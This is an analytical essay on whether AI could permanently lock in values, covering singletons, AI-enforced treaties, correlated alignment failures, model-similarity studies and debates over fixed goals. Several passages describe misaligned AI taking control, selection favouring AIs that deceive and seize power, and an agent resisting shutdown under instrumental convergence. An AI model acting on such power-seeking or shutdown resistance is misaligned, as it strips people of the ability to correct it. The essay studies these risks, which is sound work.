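No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this weak evidence against lock-in, because they think AGI could remove the main reasons governments have changed.

**Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. Other countries can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to defeat it or to make it look worse by comparison.

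**Ageing and death.** Caplan considers succession by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems needn't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons first, so ending ageing alone wouldn't add much stability.

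**New technology.** Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented every important technology. Even before then, a new technology would be unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to defeat a dominant institution. But if the institution wanted to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone, a technology that led people to want a different government would force it to give up one of these aims.

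**Rebellion.** Coups usually need soldiers or officials to help, or at least not to intervene. Loyal AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials. A popular uprising without their help would probably fail against a far stronger government.

Some of these pressures also help to correct bad governments. Bostrom points out that if a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may gradually reach those who stay. More successful societies can serve as a model for reform or revolution. None of this would help people living under a bad singleton. A good singleton might keep varied societies within its borders to reduce the danger.

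### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid. They are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift, where they know of no convincing objection to complete stability but can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop all economic and technological progress if necessary. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and leave more time for unpredictable physical events and encounters with aliens. They consider aliens the most likely cause of an upset. Setting aliens aside, they think a stable society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible. They also give a more cautious figure of at least 20 percent, which they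 think the arguments support fairly robustly. Both estimates are of the chance that such a society is possible, so the chance that someone actually creates one must be lower.

### What the argument assumes about alignment and learning

The argument depends on solving alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned systems to end up in charge if people keep building more powerful AI without solving it, so failure wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in.

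The institution's goals must also stay the same as its AI systems learn. Unless those systems stored their goals separately from the rest of their knowledge, even a rare kind of drift could matter over a million years, and no practical test would run long enough to detect it. The best solution is to use fresh copies of the original mind, because drift can't build up in a mind that keeps starting again. But a fresh copy has to learn about the present before it can judge anything, and the more the world has changed, the more it must learn and the more chances it has to drift. The institution could avoid this by stopping most change, but it would give up a great deal by doing so.

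In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik is unsure whether any civilisation will manage to keep its values fixed. Tomasik says that agents have a strong incentive to preserve their goals, but that doing so seems very hard in complex and especially in chaotic systems. Tomasik adds that a civilisation's values might drift far from ours before it locked them in.

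Reflection could also limit which values an institution can keep. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions that keep doing philosophy might eventually reach similar conclusions, for example if there are moral facts to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy could keep very different values.

### Immortality, rot and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module.

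Hanson develops the point about rot in *Will World Government Rot?*. As programmers add features to a large program and adapt it to new hardware, its parts come to depend on one another in more ways. Further changes become expensive, and eventually someone replaces the whole program. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, and older firms tend to grow more slowly. Hanson later added a reference to a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that ancient states decayed over time. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, Hanson says that people can maintain a car or a building almost indefinitely by replacing worn parts, but that this rarely works for complex systems that keep adapting, because their parts no longer separate neatly.

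People who argue that lock-in is possible can reply that their argument relies on resets and repairs as well as immortality. A stored program doesn't rot if nobody edits it. Software that does rot becomes harder to change, so a decaying world government might become less competent while keeping the same values. People replace old software because they have something better, and a dominant institution could prevent anyone from offering a better government. But an institution could rot so badly that it could no longer detect or defeat its rivals, and the parts that deal with a changing world most need to adapt.

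Hanson also doubts that one system will suddenly become powerful enough to take over. That is only one way a singleton could form, since most of the major powers might also agree to create a dominant institution. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so it couldn't keep its values forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would still count a billion years as lock-in.

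Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's proposed remedy. MacAskill wants humanity to reflect on its values for a long time before committing to any, and favours some limits on competition in the meantime. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to enforce those limits could cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. MacAskill had noticed a similar problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", in which we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson's objection assumes that a central power could lock in values, so it doesn't count against the feasibility of lock-in.

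Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his essay series arguing that this could be the most important century in history, because the series covers it only briefly. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and rulers' inability to monitor everyone. It could also leave governments with less to improve, and so less reason to stay open to change. Competition between societies seems harder to remove, because even a government with total control at home could face an attack from outside.

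Karnofsky replies that competition might end anyway. The first developer of advanced AI could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries within months, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first would produce a single dominant system, and recent AI developers have had far smaller leads. A singleton by definition has no rivals of comparable power, so Karnofsky's doubt is mostly about whether one will form.

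### Changing concepts and internal factions

In *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023), Wolf Tivy argues that a singleton would fall apart even without rivals, because successful values change the world until they no longer fit it. In Tivy's example, liberty was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America but has become ambiguous, partly because of its own success. Rapid progress in AI could do the same to the idea of a human person.

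A stored mind could handle this better than a written constitution because it could consider each new case. But if the concept of a person no longer applied to most beings, fresh copies of the mind might disagree about what to do, and their original values might not settle the disagreement. The institution could then choose arbitrarily or prevent the changes that caused the problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that even incoherent values might last if an institution stopped all philosophical progress. Tivy's objection is therefore more serious for a singleton that aims to keep learning.

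Tivy also expects internal conflict. Every large organisation has departments whose practical interests clash even if they agree on ultimate values. Tivy thinks that without an outside threat to unite them, the parts of a singleton would compete and sometimes go to war. The best reply is that human departments fight partly because their members want money, status or power for themselves, and copies of a properly aligned AI would have no private interests. They might still interpret their shared goal differently, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that one central source should interpret it for everyone. This would be harder across interstellar distances, where messages take years to arrive.

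Tivy's third argument comes from mathematical logic. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, it also can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for an AI trying to prove that successors that reason the same way will keep its values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, spent about twenty years looking for designs with provably stable values and didn't find one.

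However, an institution only needs the probability that its values will change to be very low, and engineers often achieve very low failure rates without proving that failure is impossible. Tivy accepts that an agent would probably become a singleton if it solved the problems of value stability and internal unity.

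## How many similar systems could fix or lose values together

Each power in a multipolar world could preserve its values as a singleton would, by storing them in AI systems, resetting those systems regularly and suppressing rebellion at home. But unlike a singleton, it would have rivals that might change its values by conquering it, outgrowing it or winning over its people. Values could still stay fixed if the powers bound themselves to a common treaty, if nobody could take territory by force, or if all the systems started with much the same values.

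### Treaties that AI enforces

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes a treaty that could last indefinitely, whereas an ordinary treaty lasts only as long as its parties choose to keep it. Two countries would enforce the treaty with loyal AI, as a single government might enforce a constitution, and each would let the other check that its military and police AI will obey the treaty.

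The hard part is the checking, because inspectors would have to read an AGI's weights well enough to know what it was trying to do. MacAskill thinks advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could make this possible in principle. Inspectors would also need to know that the weights they had read were the ones running the robots, and that no hidden factory was building more robots. Both countries might accept these inspections to avoid war and economic conflict.

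The terms of such a treaty determine how much it locks in. If it only banned attacks, each country could still change its own values. A treaty that also fixed the goals of all future AI systems would allow much less change. It could also be harder to amend than a single ruler's constitution. If amendments required unanimous consent and each party had an independent 50 percent chance of agreeing, two parties would approve a change 25 percent of the time and ten parties about 0.1 percent of the time.

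### Territory that nobody can take

Values might also last in a world without treaties if it had "defence-dominance", which means that holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found new weapons. If people had already invented every important technology and defenders still had the advantage, no new weapon would end it, and even fairly weak powers could keep what they had.

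Star systems are the extreme case of something easy to defend, because an attacker might have to travel for years to reach a defender who can draw on a whole star's energy. If they are that easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them forever. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Owners could trade afterwards, but their final holdings would still depend heavily on the initial allocation.

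MacAskill thinks this division could happen soon after an intelligence explosion. A few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. But settlers might need thousands or millions of years to secure a distant region. A power that could stop its rivals from launching for that long would end up with most of the reachable universe, even if it never defeated them on Earth.

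Secure borders fix who owns what, but owners can still change their minds, including in response to ideas from abroad. Defence-dominance therefore locks in values only if the owners also prevent their own values from drifting. It does remove one common remedy for bad government, since nobody could invade to stop a tyranny.

### Many systems built to one specification

Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a world in which all sufficiently advanced people or cultures accept the same basic values. AI developers could come close to this by accident. If every company trained its models on much the same text and gave them nearly the same specification, millions of separate systems might make the same choices about anything important. Nobody would have to seize power, so people might not notice until other values had disappeared.

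MacAskill describes a similar process among people. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and are replaced by younger ones with better views, and moral progress may work in the same way. If people could choose the preferences of their AI systems, and eventually of their children, most might choose whatever their society already approved of. People might also use technology to make their convictions impossible to change, perhaps under social pressure. The moral views of one period could then become permanent even without a dictator.

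However, a shared specification doesn't guarantee shared behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had AI models write requests that set two of these values against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that a move to cloud computing would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

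Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. On over 220,000 requests, at least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly, and on over 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

The five OpenAI models in the test had the same published specification, yet they disagreed strongly on more than 26,000 requests, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Some of the specification's principles are vague, and others conflict, such as assuming that users have good intentions and refusing potentially dangerous help. When three models judged whether answers complied with the specification, any two of them agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time.

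The researchers designed the requests to force hard choices, so the results don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Systems can also disagree about many details while sharing the values that matter most for the long-run future. But developers who wanted near-identical systems would probably need a far more precise specification or copies of the same weights.

### Whether many systems are safer than one

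Similarity also weakens the main argument that a multipolar world would be safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with a large population of AGIs than with a single one, even if each had, in their example, only a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values, because humanity might need only a "critical mass" of aligned systems to survive. Even without a critical mass, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. If two AI systems were evenly matched, human help might decide which one won.

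The large population is much less reassuring if its systems tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there are n systems, each with probability p of being aligned, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The expected share of aligned systems is always p, but the variance of that share is

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding more systems shrinks only the second term in the square brackets. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred systems spread the risk about as well as two independent ones, and a million would do hardly any better.

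The table uses 100 systems and p = 0.1. The last three columns need a further assumption about where the correlation comes from. Here, with probability ρ, one shared cause, such as a flaw in a common training method, decides the outcome for all 100 systems. Otherwise, the outcomes are independent.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of aligned share | None aligned | At least 5 aligned | At least 50 aligned |
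|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | 0.003% | 98% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 10 points | 9% | 89% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 21 points | 45% | 54% | 5% |
| 1 | 30 points | 90% | 10% | 10% |

With a correlation of 1, a hundred systems are exactly as risky as a single one.

The number of aligned systems needed to protect humanity matters as much as the correlation between systems. If five in a hundred are enough, a diverse population is far safer than a single system. If half are needed, a diverse population almost never has enough, and a single system with a 10 percent chance of being aligned is safer.

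Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worry that AI systems might fight long wars in which humanity became a "civilian casualty". They accept that if such wars were likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single system might be safer. We estimate that if five aligned systems are enough and the correlation is 0, the population is the better choice as long as the chance of avoiding a ruinous war is above about 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, that chance has to be above about 19 percent.

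### How similar current models are

Some evidence on how similar today's models are comes from their answers to open-ended questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave over 70 language models 100 questions with many good answers, based on real users' requests, and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. Among the 25 models they report on in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

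For comparison, answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would score higher even if they expressed different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using pairs of answers with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

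Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the ideas directly. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 81 percent mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the pattern might just reflect human habits. Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

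Some of the similarity is easy to reduce. When the researchers told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A default that a one-line instruction can change isn't locked in, but most users will never write that instruction.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 106 models, using 150,000 queries for each, and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. They placed people and models on the same ten scales, which cover values such as security, tradition and achievement. They concluded that advanced models share a narrow core of values at the edge of the human range. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were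 from each other.

Their figures suggest that this core isn't very narrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 units from the average person, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.536 away. The two models must therefore be at least about 0.97 units apart, almost twice the average distance of 0.527 between people. New versions in the same model family also had different values from earlier ones, so developers are still changing the values. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model would do with real power.

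*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the preferences of different language models grow more similar as the models get larger, and calls this "utility convergence". If the trend continues, the most powerful systems could also have the most similar preferences.

None of these studies measures the correlation in the formula, which concerns whether systems are aligned. Two models could write the same metaphor and still differ in whether they would try to seize power. The stress test of OpenAI's models comes a little closer to measuring this. In a random sample of its requests, at least one of the five models appeared to break the specification 23.9 percent of the time, and all five appeared to do so 1.1 percent of the time. If the models had failed independently and equally often, all five would have failed together on fewer than one in a million requests. In the shared-cause model behind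 the table, these rates imply a correlation of roughly 0.2.

That is only a rough guide to future risks. The five models came from one company, some requests may have had no compliant answer, and giving a bad answer is very different from having a bad goal. Still, treating models from the same developer as independent attempts at alignment would be unwise.

### Feedback between models and their users

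Models could also make people's opinions more alike, and then learn from those opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. In it, one AI system and a group of users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users make their own noisy measurements and also consult the AI, which bases its answer on what the users believe. Users don't realise that the AI's answer already includes their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from this inflated confidence and passes it on to all the users.

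Let N be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

even though every user keeps making accurate measurements. Otherwise, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, the group gets stuck if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. A larger group doesn't always make this more likely, because people may give each member's opinion less weight as the group grows.

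Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority got its views from the people, but they believed it was an expert. On all four topics, which included population decline and American campaign finance, opinions converged near one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how the loop could work but not how strong it is in real life.

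Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, version changes had a negative effect on all six measures, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

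Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. Their measure also covers what people wrote about rather than what they believed, and people can discuss fewer topics without changing their minds. Another study of WildChat, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), found that ChatGPT adapted its language to its users more than they adapted to it in all eight languages examined. That result is about style, so we can't tell from it which side changes the other's opinions more.

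### How selection could destroy values

A multipolar world might keep the wrong values, or it might fail to keep any. If some systems spend everything they have on growth while others spend part of it on art, leisure or people's welfare, the first group will gradually control more of the world, because small differences in growth rates add up over long periods.

Bostrom described this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, minds that run on computers replace more and more of their abilities with efficient standard modules, until nobody conscious is left to enjoy the results. Another scenario concerns activities such as humour, music and play, which may have evolved partly because they advertise a person's abilities. Selection might eliminate these activities if minds could prove their abilities more efficiently, for example through direct inspection. Bostrom thought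 only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution, although a bad singleton would also be dangerous.

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies the same reasoning to space. Settlers who reach a new star system must decide how long to stay, how much of its resources to use, and how many ships to send onwards. Nobody can travel faster than light, so settlers who stop to enjoy what they have found may never catch up with those who move on. The front of the expansion would fill with the descendants of whoever turned resources into new ships most effectively, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

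Natural selection requires only that things vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems can meet all three conditions. Developers try many designs, build new models from old ones, and keep those that bring in money or military strength. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power, even if no developer wants such systems.

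In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Votes and consumer choices may also have less influence. These losses could reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

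Selection of this kind could itself end in lock-in. Once systems that cared only about growth owned everything, no powerful actor would be left to restore other values.

### Defence, coalitions and repeated attempts

If defenders have a large enough advantage, slow-growing systems can keep what they already own. Their share of the total would shrink as others expanded, but they could still use their own territory as they liked. Unclaimed territory would go to the fastest settlers, unless the systems divided it up before anyone set out to settle it.

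Systems with values other than expansion might also decide to grow as fast as possible now and use what they gain to pursue those values later. A system that wanted many happy people to exist in the distant future could settle as many stars as a system that wanted only to expand. This works only if the values can be satisfied after a long delay and the system keeps its goal unchanged until then.

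Coalitions also offer protection, since the rivals of the strongest AI system would have an obvious reason to combine against it, as European states repeatedly did against Napoleon. But coalitions respond best to open aggression. If a system grew by making better products and buying up resources, its rivals might have no clear moment to act, and some of them would profit from trading with it.

A multipolar world also gives developers more than one chance to get alignment right. If the first AGI can't take over, people can study its failures and build a better one. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, 22 independent attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one aligned system, and learning from mistakes should improve the odds. Even a dangerous system might do limited harm if there were enough aligned systems to contain it.

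However, the first failure has to be survivable. If attacking is much easier than defending, one badly aligned system might do enough damage to prevent a second attempt. People also have to notice what went wrong, which is harder if a system hides its goals. And if developers train each new model on the outputs of earlier ones, the same hidden flaw could persist through every attempt.

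## Whether a fixed goal prevents general intelligence

The plans for locking in values all rely on AI systems that keep the same goals for a very long time and are capable enough to govern, do research and win wars. Some scientists and philosophers doubt that any system could do both, because they think a mind is generally intelligent only if it can revise its own goals. If they are right, a fixed goal would limit a singleton's capability, and a rival that could revise its goals might eventually overtake it.

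Some critics of fixed goals make weaker claims, such as that a narrow goal can't broaden by itself, or that general intelligence doesn't need a fixed goal. Neither claim would be much of a problem for a singleton, since its makers could give it a broad goal from the start.

### Deutsch's argument from creativity

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the boldest claim. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that an AGI could have no fixed, testable criterion for a successful output. The argument has roughly five steps:

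1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, which takes more than choosing among existing ones.
2. Nobody can know in advance which ideas a new explanation will need.
3. A generally intelligent mind must therefore be free to consider any idea, and must decide for itself which ones to pursue.
4. It makes those decisions using its objectives. These are ideas too and may be mistaken, so it must be able to criticise and improve them.
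5. A program with a fixed objective can't do this, so it isn't generally intelligent.

Deutsch mainly contrasts AGI with chess programs. He says that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from narrowing the program's search further to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game.

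Deutsch defended the second step in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argued that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would help supply the world with electricity, and that a machine unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. He concluded that a creative machine can't be obedient.

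Pinker agreed that such a machine would need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why it would also need unlimited goals. Deutsch replied that it would need values to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that it would eventually reach a dead end if it couldn't change those values.

Pinker's distinction is a good one. An engineer who switches from steam to uranium has changed plans but still wants to generate electricity. Deutsch needs a case where someone can solve a problem only by giving up the final goal. The best candidates are impossible tasks. People who try to build a perpetual motion machine can make progress only if they stop trying and ask why it can't work. But someone whose final goal was cheap energy could drop the machine without giving up that goal.

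Deutsch also uses prehistory as evidence. Our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years, yet almost nothing changed within any one lifetime. He suggests that their cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that the children became unable to want anything new. This may be true, but small populations and the lack of writing could also explain much of the slow progress.

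### Goals that cover only one domain

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg make a narrower argument about whether a specialised system could become a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation, just by getting better at what it already does. Their main example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess and other board games.

They define a desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about. A desire is "productive" to the extent that it can guide behaviour in varied situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, because when the rabbit finds salad, it forms a new desire to eat it. AlphaZero's desire to reach a winning position on a digital board can lead only to other desires about the board. If AlphaZero had the more productive desire to win chess matches, it might try to persuade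 people to play against it.

The argument then runs as follows:

- An agent needs both beliefs and desires in order to act.
- The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. Looking out of the window can tell you whether it is raining, but not whether to want rain.
- An agent can therefore get new desires only from the ones it already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
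- A desire that comes from another desire can't be more productive than its source. Wanting to win the game can lead AlphaZero to want to move a pawn, but wanting to move a pawn can't lead it to want to win.
- A specialised agent therefore stays specialised unless something outside it changes its desires.

Under Jebari and Lundborg's argument, a system with the fixed goal "maximize the number of paper clips" could be a general agent from the start. They consider this goal a very productive desire, which could even lead the system to take up chess if beating AlphaZero would help it make more paper clips. However, they think nobody is likely to build such a system by mistake.

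Critics reply that the argument leaves out how AI systems get their first desires. A neural network starts with random settings and no desires. A training algorithm then adjusts the settings until the network acts as if it wants to win a game. The same process could give a network broad desires if its training environment were varied enough. The change comes from "outside" if we call only the network the agent, but not if we treat the network and the algorithm as one system that modifies itself.

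Jebari and Lundborg could argue that the training algorithm is outside the agent. That would save their conclusion, which they present as good news about AI risk. But the conclusion is much less reassuring if ordinary training counts as an outside influence, because developers routinely train systems in varied environments.

The critics also argue that achieving its own desires better than any human could does not make AlphaZero superintelligent at chess. By that standard, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent too. Intelligence in the usual sense includes the ability to achieve many different goals.

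### Whether general minds need an outermost goal

People are generally intelligent, and they don't seem to have one fixed final goal. The blogger nostalgebraist uses this observation to question a common picture of AGI in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). In that picture, the system's outermost loop pursues a single final goal and decides which abilities to use, and nothing the system learns can change the goal. Writers on the subject call such a system a "wrapper-mind", because the goal is wrapped around everything else.

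Nostalgebraist points out that an agent's competence comes entirely from its abilities, not from the "wrapper", the fixed goal that directs them. An agent can't work out how to win at chess, prove a theorem or guess what another person is thinking just from wanting paperclips. Each of these skills can serve many goals, and people use them without having a fixed goal. People's goals change during their lives, and they often welcome the change. Humans also became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a wrapper.

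A general mind doesn't need a fixed final goal, but it might still be able to have one. This matters for safety because an AGI with a bad fixed goal would resist correction, while one without a fixed goal might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as many people are.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training would tend to produce wrapper-minds anyway. If training rewards a system for pursuing one objective, any other goal will sometimes distract it and lower its score. Training will gradually remove such goals, starting with the most distracting ones.

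Others argue that capable minds would keep their own goals from changing. For example, a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon has good reason, while she is human, to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The human and the werewolf might also stop their goals from changing by agreeing on a compromise and binding themselves to it.

Natural selection is some evidence against both arguments. It has favoured reproduction for billions of years, yet people use contraception and some join monasteries. Training removes a distracting goal only if the goal hurts performance in situations that come up during training and the process happens to find something better. Training could stop long before the system had a single goal. Most people also make little effort to freeze their current goals, although they might do more if they could edit their own minds.

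### Many values as a guide to what matters

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that several values work better than one. He starts from the number of things an agent could do next. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more choices than a chessboard. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

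Heylighen argues that animals avoid the frame problem because they have many partly independent values that direct their attention. Pain, hunger, fear and curiosity each respond to different situations, so a hungry animal that hears a twig crack may suddenly care more about escaping than eating. These values often conflict, and Heylighen thinks the conflict is useful because it keeps any one value from pushing the animal to extremes. Language models also avoid the frame problem, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and use both to find a plausible next step.

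Heylighen thinks that if a developer forced such a model to judge everything by its effect on paperclip production, the model would lose its sense of what is relevant and have to trace endless chains of consequences. In his view, this would make it less intelligent, even at making paperclips.

The chess example weakens this argument. The best chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they beat every human player without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they have learned which moves are worth examining. An agent in a complicated world needs such shortcuts too, but one final goal can shape thousands of them. Heylighen describes animals' values in much the same way, as stand-ins for the single standard of evolutionary fitness. The argument would hold for a system that had to check every small step against its final goal, but a designer has no reason to build a system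 that way.

Heylighen also warns that a system under pressure to maximise one measure will look for loopholes, as scientists do when universities judge them by how many papers they publish. That is a serious danger, but a system that finds clever loopholes doesn't lack intelligence.

### Armstrong's case for the orthogonality thesis

The main opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals so complicated that the agent would need years to check what they were. Armstrong defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals effectively in varied situations.

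Armstrong begins with theoretical agents such as AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that would pursue whatever reward signal it received better than almost any other agent. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine a similar agent with unlimited resources designing a system that could exist in our world and pursue the same goal. If it could succeed, then an intelligent agent with that goal is possible. Anyone who says that some goal is incompatible with intelligence must also say that a human society couldn't build an effective system to pursue it, even with a million years and vast resources.

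Armstrong next argues that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Human goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and an AI modelled on a person could have any of them. Developers could widen the range by combining a capable system with a simple overseer, which would punish or erase the system unless it made progress towards some measurable goal. Armstrong compares this to holding a gun to someone's head, which makes them work hard at whatever the gunman wants without making them less intelligent.

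Armstrong then extends the argument to superintelligence. If developers could build an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. The human-level AI would use the oracle to predict the results of each possible action, then choose the action that best served its goal. Together, they would form a superintelligent system with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis would therefore have to believe that nobody could ever build an oracle.

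Deutsch would probably accept that consequence. In his view, a system that could answer questions by creating new explanations would have its own aims, and nobody could count on it to keep answering. Armstrong assumes that people can give a general problem-solver a goal it had no part in choosing. Deutsch denies this, so thought experiments alone won't settle their disagreement.

Even if Armstrong is right, the thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this claim and then reason as if it meant something much stronger, that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in the AI systems people actually build. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that they will be related, because among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead naturally to gaining intelligence and keeping options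 open will tend to have an advantage. That pressure would be strongest in a multipolar world, because a singleton with a less useful goal would have no rivals to replace it.

### Why a narrow goal can require wide ability

Even a fixed goal that sounds narrow can require a broad range of skills. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources, improve its own abilities and protect itself, an idea Bostrom called instrumental convergence. A system whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would need steel, permits and customers, so it would benefit from understanding both commodity markets and people. It would also need to defend its factories and keep anyone from switching it off.

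The same reasoning applies to a mind whose goals keep changing, since money and security would help with most goals it might have. The wrapper debate therefore matters less to whether an AGI would seek power than to whether people could talk it out of it.

Heylighen objects that no agent could carry out such plans because the obstacles are endless. For a paperclip maker, they include hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. But a paperclip maker doesn't have to remove every obstacle. Human companies survive by dealing with the most likely and most expensive ones, and a more intelligent system could do the same.

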